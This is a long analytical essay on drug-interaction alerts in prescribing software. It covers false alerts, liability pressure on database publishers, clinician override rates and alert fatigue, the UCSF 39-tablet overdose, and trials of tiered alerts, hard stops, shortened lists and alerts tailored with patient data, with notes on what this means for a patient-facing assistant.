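A lookup by drug pair takes only two drug names, so it returns the same record for a healthy 30-year-old and for a 90-year-old with failing kidneys. The record may say that the risk depends on dose, but software that displays a warning whenever a record exists will display it at any dose. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) says that most current systems work roughly this way. It cites a study of statins in which more than half of the interaction alerts were inappropriate because the software ignored the statin's dose.

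To see how much the missing facts matter, Chou and colleagues wrote decision rules for eight kinds of drug interaction whose alerts doctors at an Arizona hospital often dismissed. The rule for citalopram, an antidepressant that can disturb heart rhythm, uses the dose, the patient's age and sex, potassium level, ECG results and several illnesses. Over three months of the hospital's records, a simple lookup would have raised 3,020 alerts. Under the rules, 1,584 of these (52%) needed no special precautions.

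The share of alerts the rules removed varied widely by interaction. They removed all 849 alerts about citalopram with other drugs that affect heart rhythm, but only 4 of the 468 about warfarin with antidepressants. Doctors had often dismissed both kinds, so frequent dismissal was a poor guide to which warnings were false. The rules rest on the judgement of a few experts, and nobody checked whether the patients came to harm.

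Wasylewicz and colleagues used patient data to filter alerts in a working hospital system. For every 1,000 orders there were 244 basic alerts. The software passed 9.6 of these on to the pharmacy staff and, by the study's count, missed none that mattered. Its positive predictive value was 41%, far above the rates in Zurich, but more than half of the alerts it passed on were still false.

Some facts are not available to any software. Chou and colleagues could not fully program their rule for adrenaline with beta-blockers because the data did not link a drug to the reason for giving it. An assistant could ask a patient why they were given a drug, but the patient may not know a recent potassium result.

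### Why publishers lean towards warning

A database publisher that leaves out a drug interaction can be sued if a patient is later injured. Needless warnings each take a few seconds of a doctor's time, across thousands of doctors, but it is hard to show that any one warning caused a later mistake. Chou and colleagues write that database developers know about complaints of over-alerting but also worry about failing to warn.

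*Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (Ridgely and Greenberg, 2012) examines the legal side of excessive alerts in the United States. Lawyers advised software companies that they might be liable for leaving out a drug interaction, and the companies responded with "massively over-inclusive" warnings. Some contracts also barred hospitals from changing severity ratings. The extra warnings shift some of the legal risk to doctors, because the software records each warning a doctor ignores.

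Ridgely and Greenberg found practically no case law to support the fear. Their search of one national database of verdicts and settlements returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over drug interactions. They add that a patient could instead argue that a system with too many warnings is useless for safety and therefore defective. They could not say which risk was greater for the companies.

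Drug labels add to the problem. Fritz and colleagues trace much of the databases' content to manufacturers' prescribing information, which aims to be complete, partly for legal reasons. If anyone objects, a publisher can point to the label to justify a warning it copied, but has to defend its own judgement if it left one out.

### Whether it is better to warn too often

There is a serious case for long lists, because a doctor can dismiss a false alert in seconds, while a missed interaction can kill. At an assumed ten seconds each, dismissing the 331 alerts that Weingart and colleagues estimate for each injury prevented would take about 55 minutes, which many people would consider worthwhile. Shortening the list is also risky. In Zurich, roughly half or more of the relevant interactions were outside the severe category, and the Swedish physicians often disagreed about which alerts mattered.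 One pharmacist in the Australian survey called it "a trap" to overlook an interaction because it seems common or minor.

But alerts vary widely around this average. Weingart and colleagues attribute 60% of the prevented injuries to 10% of the alerts. By that estimate, preventing one injury takes about 55 alerts from this tenth or about 745 from the rest. At ten seconds each, those 745 alerts would take about two hours.

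False alerts may be worth the time they take, but each one can also make people pay less attention to the next, which is a stronger objection. Suppose a short list catches four problems per 1,000 prescriptions and a long list catches five. If the extra alerts cause doctors to ignore more than one in five of the correct warnings they would otherwise have followed, the long list protects fewer patients than the short one. The case for a longer list therefore depends on how readers behave after many false alerts.

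Part of the disagreement disappears if a database can hold an entry without triggering an alert. Fritz and colleagues propose keeping the full list one click away and limiting automatic alerts to a short list of interactions that require action in most of the patients concerned. This would suit a doctor who knows when to look something up. It would help less if the doctor doesn't suspect a problem, and it would not help a patient who has already asked whether two medicines are safe together.

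### What a false alert costs a patient who reads it alone

The experts in these studies dismissed most alerts because they had the patient's test results and knew why each drug had been chosen. A patient at home usually has only the warning. Checkers open to the public may also warn more often. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* found that the public checker Drugs.com reported about 1.5 times as many interactions as Micromedex. Drugs.com even flagged pioglitazone with metformin, which doctors routinely prescribe together for diabetes. One likely reason for the higher count is that Drugs.com combines data from four suppliers, including Micromedex, and so can repeat false alerts from all four.

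In the Swedish data, the database recommended avoiding a combination 25 times, and the physicians thought action was justified in four of those cases. It recommended switching to another drug 106 times, and they agreed with 11. A patient who followed every recommendation literally would have given up or replaced many medicines unnecessarily.

*Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* argues that warnings without evidence of actual harm can lead to the underuse of safe and effective medicines. This is a plausible mechanism, not a measured rate, and many patients would call a pharmacist instead. But stopping a drug could be far more dangerous than taking both for someone with a new stent who reads that aspirin and clopidogrel together can cause serious bleeding. An assistant that knows only the two drug names cannot tell that patient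 from someone who was prescribed clopidogrel and added aspirin for a headache.

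## What clinicians do with warnings

A correct warning protects a patient only if someone responds to it appropriately, which is the sixth premise. Most of the evidence comes from doctors and pharmacists, because prescribing software routinely records when they override a warning.

### How often clinicians override

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts, including allergy and dose alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts. Two later reviews pooled results for drug interaction alerts alone: *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) and *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025).

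Large studies of individual hospitals found similar rates. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) counted them at a hospital in Medina.

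| Source | Interaction alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Poly and colleagues | Range across studies up to 2019 | 56.3–95.6% |
| *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* | 16 studies, pooled | 90% (95% confidence interval 85–95%) |
| O'Sullivan and colleagues | 44 studies reviewed, pooled rate | 79.8% (73.0–86.7%) |
| *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* | 38,409 very severe alerts, 2019–2021 | 88.2% |
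| Alsaidan and colleagues | 318,809 alerts, 2015–2017 | 97.3% |
| Alanazi and colleagues | 7,098 alerts, 2020 | 92.2% |

The pooled averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. In the 2024 review, almost all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Some of those differences come from the software. Riyadh's inpatient system produced 323 alerts of all kinds for every 100 medicines doctors ordered. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin could set off several warnings about duplicate drugs.

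### Why an override is not in itself an error

Experts mostly judged that only 3–16% of alerts called for action, so a doctor who overrode 90% of them could have been right every time.

The override rate also doesn't show whether a doctor overrode the right alerts. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts matter. One doctor reads them all and accepts exactly those 10. Another accepts 10 at random and, on average, catches one that matters. Both doctors have an override rate of 90%.

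Doctors who override an alert often have a plan to manage the risk. If an alert advises monitoring, a doctor who keeps both drugs and orders a blood test has followed the advice, but the software still records an override. In Medina, doctors most often said that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), or that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. Others deferred to another party, although other users often can't see the reason.

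The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are weak evidence of what they were thinking. In Riyadh, doctors selected no reason for 38% of overrides. When they typed a reason of their own, 68% of the entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh".

Doctors do respond to advice that someone has already checked against the patient's case. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors overrode 88% of very severe alerts. Pharmacists then reviewed some of those overrides, and the doctors accepted 79% of their recommendations. The pharmacists seldom recommended a change, so the doctors heard only about the few overrides that seemed to matter. Doctors may also find a colleague harder to ignore than a pop-up.

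### The clinicians who overrode most

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined overrides of drug interaction warnings at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee had approved the software's roughly 5,000 interaction rules, and the hospitals had refined them over time to reduce false alerts, which should have made the warnings easier to trust.

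The software sorted drug interactions into three levels. It blocked the most dangerous combinations until the doctor stopped one of the drugs, and displayed the mildest warnings without interrupting. The study covered the middle level, interactions likely to cause serious injury, where a clinician had to cancel the order or give a reason for going ahead. From 2009 to 2011 the software produced 24,849 of these alerts, and clinicians accepted 40%.

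To judge the overrides, the researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates among those who had received at least 20 alerts. They drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. Because the sample came only from these clinicians, the average clinician may have done better.

A panel of a physician and a pharmacist considered 338 of the overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk in several ways:

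| Main risk | Inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Sharp fall in blood pressure | 45 |
| Serotonin syndrome, seizures or both | 50 |
| Harm to the heart, such as a dangerous rhythm | 26 |
| Priapism, a prolonged and painful erection | 13 |
| Other risks, duplicated drugs or weakened treatment | 24 |

The study counted possible harms, not actual injuries. The panel also classed whole types of combination as inappropriate before anyone reviewed the patients' charts in detail. One example was the erectile dysfunction drug sildenafil with the prostate drug tamsulosin, which together can lower blood pressure too far. A doctor with a good reason to prescribe such a pair could still have failed the test.

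The chart review of the 338 appropriate overrides found that clinicians often did not do what they had promised. In 121 overrides, the clinician had promised to monitor the patient as recommended, but the reviewers found the relevant test within a set period, such as two weeks for a digoxin level, in only 43 (35.5%). Of 35 promises to adjust the dose, 21 led to an adjustment or suitable monitoring.

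Clinicians took the intended action after 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of the full sample was both appropriate and followed by that action. Some patients may have had tests elsewhere that their records didn't show. Staff physicians took the intended action after 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 83% for nurses.

### Why judgements of overrides vary so widely

In the abstract of their review, Poly and colleagues report that between 0% and 95% of overrides of interaction warnings were appropriate, depending on the study. The upper figure is doubtful, since the highest value for interactions in the review's table is 84%. Even so, O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range, with 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides being inappropriate.

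The results differ partly because researchers examined different kinds of override. The zero comes from an intensive care study by Rehr and colleagues. Its title refers to "inaccurate warning" overrides, which suggests it covered only cases where the clinician said the alert was wrong. A study of all overrides would include many other reasons, some of them better.

A hospital can also have a high share of appropriate overrides because its software produces many useless warnings, which doctors are right to ignore. In Riyadh, where doctors overrode 97% of interaction alerts, pharmacists judged 31 of the 37 overrides they sampled appropriate. Removing a hospital's worst alerts could lower the share of appropriate overrides even if its doctors behave as before.

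These explanations don't fully account for the gap between two studies that share several authors and both covered outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. One judged 12% of interaction overrides appropriate, while the other, by Slight and colleagues, judged 68.2% appropriate. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose their samples and defined "appropriate". The figure from Slight and colleagues would drop to 43% if an override counted as appropriate only when the clinician also carried out the intended action.

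Agreement between reviewers doesn't solve this problem. Reviewers in the studies that Poly and colleagues covered agreed closely, with kappa scores of 0.79 to 0.97, but the reviewers in each study had first settled on shared criteria. The scores show that they applied those criteria consistently. Another team with stricter criteria could agree just as closely on a very different answer.

### Harm after an override

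Researchers could better judge whether an override was sound by following patients afterward, but few have done so. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

Poly and colleagues describe the most informative comparison, a prospective study of intensive care patients in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists judged whether each override was appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, then decided whether a medicine had injured the patient (an adverse drug event).

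| Overridden alerts | Adverse events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| All types studied | 2.7 | 16.5 |

After adjustment for patients' age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. Inappropriate overrides were also associated with an extra 2.25 days in intensive care. The reviewers therefore seem to have identified real danger, although other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap.

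The rates probably overstate how often overrides caused injury. Of 56 recorded events, 52 were only possibly due to the medicine, and the study counted a marked change on a heart tracing as an injury even if the patient felt nothing. But it followed patients only until they left hospital. Muscle damage from simvastatin usually takes longer than an intensive care stay to develop, so the study would have missed most harm of that kind.

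Wong, Amato and Seger (2017) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of intensive care patients, *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides*. Clinicians overrode more than 47,000 alerts, and the vast majority of these overrides were appropriate. The researchers found seven adverse events in their sample, which were more likely after an inappropriate override.

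In the prospective study, almost nine in ten inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings led to no recorded injury. A doctor who dismisses an important warning will therefore usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that such warnings are safe to ignore.

Overriding a warning can be fatal. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation facility with a mistake in her dose of digoxin, a heart drug. A pharmacist had entered 625 micrograms instead of about 62, and the software warned that this exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the doctor, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without doing so. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

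### Overload or repetition

Researchers often blame bad overrides on alert fatigue, a decline in attention after many warnings of little use. It is hard to study because, as Ray and Wilson (2026) point out, the criteria for deciding whether someone has it are poorly defined.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two possible mechanisms. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. In that case, clinicians who get more alerts per visit should accept a smaller share of them. The second is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it. In that case, the response to a new alert should be strongest at first and then decline.

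The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and 1.27 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

The results for reminders were mostly consistent with overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so a heavy caseload alone does not explain the pattern.

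If the first result holds across the range, sending more reminders can lead clinicians to act on fewer. Suppose one clinician gets three reminders per visit and another gets six. The second would accept each reminder about a third as often (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Despite getting twice as many, the second would accept about 31% fewer in total (2 × 0.34 ≈ 0.69). This is an observational comparison of different clinicians, so patients with complicated illnesses may account for some of the effect.

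The test of desensitisation was much weaker. Only six new reminders had enough data, and none concerned drug interactions. Just one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a drop, possibly because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study that supports desensitisation. In that study, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Repetition may therefore still reduce responses to some alerts.

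The clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. That rate had almost no room to fall, so these alerts could show little about whether acceptance declined. A typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and nearly a third were repeats for the same patient. After overriding an alert once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. They may not have been paying attention, or they may have sensibly declined to reconsider a decision every time the patient needed a new prescription.

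Ancker and colleagues suggest probability matching as another reason for high override rates. People tend to respond to a signal about as often as responding has proved worthwhile. If one alert in ten has been useful, a clinician may come to act on about one in ten, even when not tired or overworked. But this habit doesn't help the clinician recognise which alert is useful.

Evidence about inappropriate overrides is sparse. Ancker and colleagues cite a study of warfarin interaction alerts in which the only factor linked to such overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time. That again points to overload, but they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

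Interviews with hospital clinicians suggest that the timing of an alert also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians typically said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. Some described little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on alerts, so they would presumably miss good ones too.

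### The overdose in San Francisco

In a 2013 case, trained staff passed over a correct warning. Robert Wachter, who led hospital medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter examines highs and lows digitizing health care new book* (2015), he says that "we gave a kid 39 antibiotic pills" when the correct dose was one.

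The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease that causes frequent infections. He had come to the university's children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). One of his regular medicines was the antibiotic Septra, a brand of sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim.

*The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that a pharmacist had to approve every medication order for a child. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* describes how the pharmacist asked a junior doctor to change a boy's order to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the order form was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the software multiplied the dose by the boy's weight (about 38.5 kg, judging by the result) and ordered 38½ tablets.

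The software warned about the overdose, but the doctor clicked out of the alert, Wachter recounts in a passage quoted by EyeWorld. The pharmacist passed over a warning too. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), a report on a talk by Wachter, says that staff often overrode alerts because there were so many. The system also didn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so the warning didn't show how large this overdose was compared with those staff were used to dismissing.

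According to Rough Type, the order then went to a robot, which collected and packed the tablets without a human check. The nurse who received them thought the dose seemed large. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse considered asking the head nurse, but didn't because the head nurse was busy. The nurse scanned the barcode on the first tablet, which confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets. The nurse wondered whether the boy was taking part in a research programme, then gave him the tablets, and he swallowed them all.

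Just after midnight, the boy complained of numbness and tingling all over his body. He later had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Skeptical Scalpel (2015) reports in *The downsides of automating health care* that the hospital's investigation named alert fatigue as one of several causes. Expectation probably also played a part. The doctor and the pharmacist had just agreed on a dose of one tablet, so they had reason to think the order was right and the warning was another false one. The barcode check made matters worse because it compared the tablets with the order and could not detect an error in the order itself. By then the nurse, who correctly suspected the dose was wrong, had more reason to trust the computer than that suspicion.

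### When the reader is a patient

Clinicians' override rates are a poor estimate of how often patients would ignore an assistant's warnings. A doctor's alert often interrupts other work, whereas the woman who takes Zocor has asked a question and is waiting for the answer. She is also unlikely to have dismissed a thousand drug warnings in the past year. A patient may be more likely to make the opposite mistake and stop a medicine she needs.

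Overload could still affect her, because a single answer can cause it. Someone who asks about ten medicines might receive a dozen warnings at once, with the most serious one in the middle. The New York evidence concerned clinicians and mostly routine reminders, so it can't show how many warnings a patient would read, but it does give developers a reason to test whether patients notice the most serious one.

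Doctors and patients differ most in what they can do after seeing a warning. A doctor who overrides one may know the patient's kidney function, and can lower the dose or order a blood test. A patient usually can't do any of this alone, so she can't rely on the two most common justifications for overriding a warning in Medina, monitoring and adjusting the dose.

A user may tell the assistant that she has taken both drugs before without trouble, but this needs checking. When doctors gave that reason for overriding a warning, Slight and colleagues accepted it only if the patient had been taking the newer drug for five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of a dose). About a fifth of the doctors' claims failed that test.

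Even clinicians who promised to monitor a patient often didn't, and patients may also forget to watch for symptoms. The woman with the new prescription has to act only once, that day, if the suggestion is to call the pharmacist before taking the first clarithromycin tablet. If she were advised instead to take both drugs and watch for muscle pain, she would have to remember the warning for the whole course and recognise the pain if it came.

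## Trials of fewer, stricter and better-targeted warnings

Hospitals have tried to improve clinicians' response to warnings by changing how the warnings look, how hard they are to dismiss and how many appear. Most studies of these changes count accepted alerts or altered prescriptions. Few follow the patients afterwards, so the effect on health may be unknown even when the effect on prescribing is clear.

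### Grading by severity

If every warning looks the same, a doctor has to read each one to find out whether it matters. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One tiered its alerts, displaying them differently according to severity, and the other did not. In the year from February 2004, clinicians accepted 29% of 31,876 alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% of 39,474 at the other.

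Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 34% at the other, but the tiered hospital had made these alerts hard stops, which block an order and can't be refused. The moderately severe alerts (29% against 10%) are better evidence for grading alerts by severity. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on the same data, suggests that clinicians at the tiered hospital were less tired of alerts because fewer interrupted them. But two hospitals can differ in many other ways, and nobody assigned the alerts at random.

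In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made the opposite change. Its own outpatient software had used a short, carefully chosen list of interactions, blocked the worst combinations and displayed the mildest warnings without interrupting. The commercial system that replaced it interrupted doctors for every interaction on a much longer list. It also displayed the warnings together when the doctor signed the orders, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click. Interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders.

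| Six-month period | Most severe alerts accepted | Medium alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, to May 2015 | 100% (blocked) | 29.3% |
| New system, from June 2015 | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Just before the hospital hid the mildest alerts | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Just after | 12.7% | 9.2% |

The old system had blocked orders for clarithromycin with simvastatin. The new one warned about the pair instead, and doctors accepted only 18% of those warnings. Across all interruptive alerts, acceptance fell from 31% to 6%. Doctors were interrupted more than five times as often but accepted roughly the same number of alerts per 100 orders, which works out at about 0.6 before the change and 0.7 after it.

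When the hospital hid the mildest alerts in March 2016, interruptions fell by half, but doctors still overrode about nine in ten of those that remained. The number of alerts therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop in acceptance. The loss of tiers, the later timing and the single click may explain more, but all three began on the same day, so nobody can separate their effects. Doctors who had stopped trusting the alerts may also have needed more than six months to start reading them again.

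Sorting warnings into tiers works only if the severity ratings are sound. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, experts agreed that severity should reflect the risks and benefits of using two drugs together. That balance depends on the patient, and the database publisher has no information about individual patients. One panellist argued that an interaction should be rated more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By that standard, clarithromycin with simvastatin belongs in the top tier because a doctor can pause the statin, even though few patients come to harm.

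### Blocking the order

Warfarin with sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim seemed an ideal combination to block, because the antibiotic makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". His team tested a "nearly hard stop" for the combination. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, clinicians could pass the block only by certifying, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs.

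In a trial that began in August 2006, the team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
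| Patients with a recorded treatment delay | 4 | – |

The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because of the four delays. Two patients had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, in some cases for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that leaving patients in the comparison group would be unethical.

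At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded, so the stop prevented roughly 85 more orders, or about 21 for each recorded delay. Whether that benefit outweighed the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to a serious bleed, which can't be determined from a count of orders. Some of the orders may also have been appropriate. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still receive both drugs, which Strom says is sometimes justified, for instance in people with HIV.

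An assistant that flatly refuses to help with a risky drug combination would have less control than the Philadelphia software, because it can't stop anyone from taking the drugs, but it could cause similar delays. A patient on warfarin who gets only a refusal may take both drugs anyway, go without the antibiotic or stop the warfarin, which raises the risk of a clot. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, describe one of the trial's unintended effects as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation", which occurred even under the care of hospital staff.

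The trial therefore supports giving a firm warning with a next step, rather than only refusing. The assistant could tell the patient not to stop warfarin without advice, and to call the prescriber or a pharmacist before the first dose of the antibiotic. The Philadelphia hospitals did something similar after the trial, when an order for both drugs prompted a call from a pharmacist, who could discuss whether the patient needed the combination.

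Blocking orders may work better for dosing errors than for drug interactions, because hardly any patient needs 39 times the normal dose. One study that Bell and colleagues count as a success used both hard and soft stops to catch dosing errors in a children's intensive care unit.

### Cutting the list

Hospitals that want fewer alerts have to decide which ones to drop, and a hospital that decides alone may worry about being sued. Fear of liability, along with disagreement between clinicians and system designers, had held up earlier progress. US experts drew up two national lists to help. One, published in *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (Phansalkar, Desai, Bell and colleagues, 2012), named 15 severe interactions that every record system should warn about.

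The panel included publishers of drug databases, sellers of record systems, academic hospitals that had built their own databases, and public and private bodies that regulate the use of medicines. Phansalkar and colleagues had the panel assess each candidate for the list by its likely consequences and severity, among other criteria. Many members would have to put the list into practice themselves, which should have made it realistic, though some also had a commercial interest in the result.

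The other list, published in *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (2013), covers interactions whose warnings need not interrupt clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive* reports that the researchers examined 4,077 drug pairs that had set off 158,794 alerts in six months, looking for those that clinicians overrode most. An expert panel then decided which ones the software could safely display without requiring a response. The panel's review was an important safeguard because doctors also override warnings that matter.

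Neither list includes guidance on the many interactions in between. The Zurich experts found many relevant interactions outside the severe category, so a hospital that displayed warnings for only 15 combinations would probably lose many useful ones.

It is unclear how many hospitals adopted either list. The hospital systems that Cornu and colleagues compared covered most of the high-priority interactions, but most of the data predate the list. Using the second list also depends on what the software can do. When the Boston hospital changed systems in 2015, its new software could not display an interaction alert without interrupting, so the hospital had to either interrupt doctors with mild warnings or hide them.

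It is also unclear how much influence a warning loses if it does not interrupt the prescriber. Bell and colleagues found four studies of these passive alerts. All four reported better prescribing, but none was a randomised trial.

### Tailoring alerts to intensive care

National drug-interaction lists have to suit every kind of patient. Most Dutch hospitals use the G-Standaard, a national database that originated in outpatient care. Dutch researchers made a list specifically for intensive care, where ordinary severity ratings fit badly. Staff there watch patients continuously and can catch some problems early, but failing kidneys or livers make other interactions more dangerous.

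In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (2019), Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues planned for intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists to rate the interactions in an online questionnaire and then discuss them at a meeting. An interaction would stay on the list if doctors should always avoid it or if it required more monitoring than intensive care patients routinely receive. The panel judged that 40% of the interactions it assessed were not relevant in intensive care, according to Bakker's thesis, *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (2023).

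The remaining interactions were still common. Bakker, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinically relevant potential drug-drug interactions in intensive care patients*, searched the records of 103,871 patients. Only half of the interactions they found met the panel's standard for relevance, but 38% of patients had received at least one relevant combination.

The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all units switch to the new alerts in random order. Nine intensive care units took part, and the plan was for one to switch each month. The researchers chose this design because five units already had interaction alerts, and they thought it would be unethical to remove those alerts to create a comparison group.

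The trial included 9,887 patients between September 2018 and September 2019, with 4,353 in the control group and 5,534 in the group with tailored alerts. The main outcome was the number of high-risk drug combinations that patients received per 1,000 drug administrations. The average was 35.6 in the control group and 26.2 with tailored alerts, which is 26% lower. After statistical adjustment, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%).

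The design helps to explain why the raw figures suggest a larger effect. A unit that switches early contributes most of its patients to the tailored group, while one that switches late contributes most of them to the control group. Suppose one unit has 20 high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations, another has 40, both treat the same number of patients each month, and the new alerts do nothing at all. The first unit has the alerts for nine months out of ten and the second for one:

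- average with the alerts: (9 × 20 + 1 × 40) ÷ 10 = 22
- average without them: (1 × 20 + 9 × 40) ÷ 10 = 38

Even if the alerts had no effect, the raw averages would show a 42% fall. Randomising the order makes a large imbalance less likely, but with only nine units one can easily happen by chance. The adjusted result is the better estimate because it accounts for the grouping of patients within units and for patient characteristics that help predict the outcome. A 12% fall from the control average means about four fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 administrations.

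In a stepped-wedge trial, the months with new alerts come later on average than the months without them, so any general improvement in prescribing over the year can look like an effect of the alerts. The protocol called for correcting for such trends only if necessary, and described the risk as small over ten months.

The trial also tested two changes at once. Five units went from a long list of alerts to a shorter one, while the other four had no interaction alerts before and gained some. The overall result supports well-chosen alerts, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from removing bad ones. Under the trial plan, every unit also received training and two reports comparing its use of risky combinations with that of the other units, and these may have changed prescribing too.

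Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a carefully chosen list can change which drugs patients receive. The reduction was smaller than the 20% the researchers had hoped for, but they measured it in drugs actually given to patients at nine hospitals rather than in clicks on a screen.

### Using the patient's own data

A list made for intensive care still applies the same warnings to every patient there. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* attributes some false alerts to missing patient data such as the QTc interval, a heart-tracing measurement that helps show a patient's risk of a dangerous rhythm. Chou and colleagues found in Arizona that rules using such data can remove many alerts, but doctors may still not follow the ones that remain.

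In Bell and colleagues' review of 69 studies, alerts that combine a drug with a laboratory result, such as a test of kidney function, improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies. Interaction alerts did so in 5 of 10. Three of those ten studies were randomised, and two of the three, the Philadelphia and Dutch trials, showed an improvement.

These counts give a small study as much weight as a large one, and most of the studies were weak. Only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes. Journals may also be less likely to publish failures. Patient data don't guarantee success either. A randomised trial by Duke and colleagues tested "context-enhanced" interaction alerts for high-risk patients, and the review lists it among the studies that found no significant effect on prescribing.

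Software can also use patient data to explain a risk. *The effectiveness of a new generation of computerized drug alerts* (2012) describes a randomised trial with 81 family doctors and 5,628 patients aged 65 or older. The alerts concerned psychotropic drugs, which can make older people fall, and showed the doctor an estimate of that patient's risk of injury. The trial was designed to address a common reason for overrides, which is that doctors believe the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The estimate gives doctors a specific risk to weigh against the benefit, instead of a general statement that the drug causes falls.

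Much of the relevant information is in free-text notes that ordinary rules can't process. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs* (De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, 2025) presents HELIOT, a system that uses a language model to read them. HELIOT retrieves a drug's ingredients and known side effects, searches the patient's notes for past reactions, and then interrupts the doctor, displays a quiet warning or displays nothing. It can take into account, for example, that a patient who once reacted to one drug later tolerated a related one.

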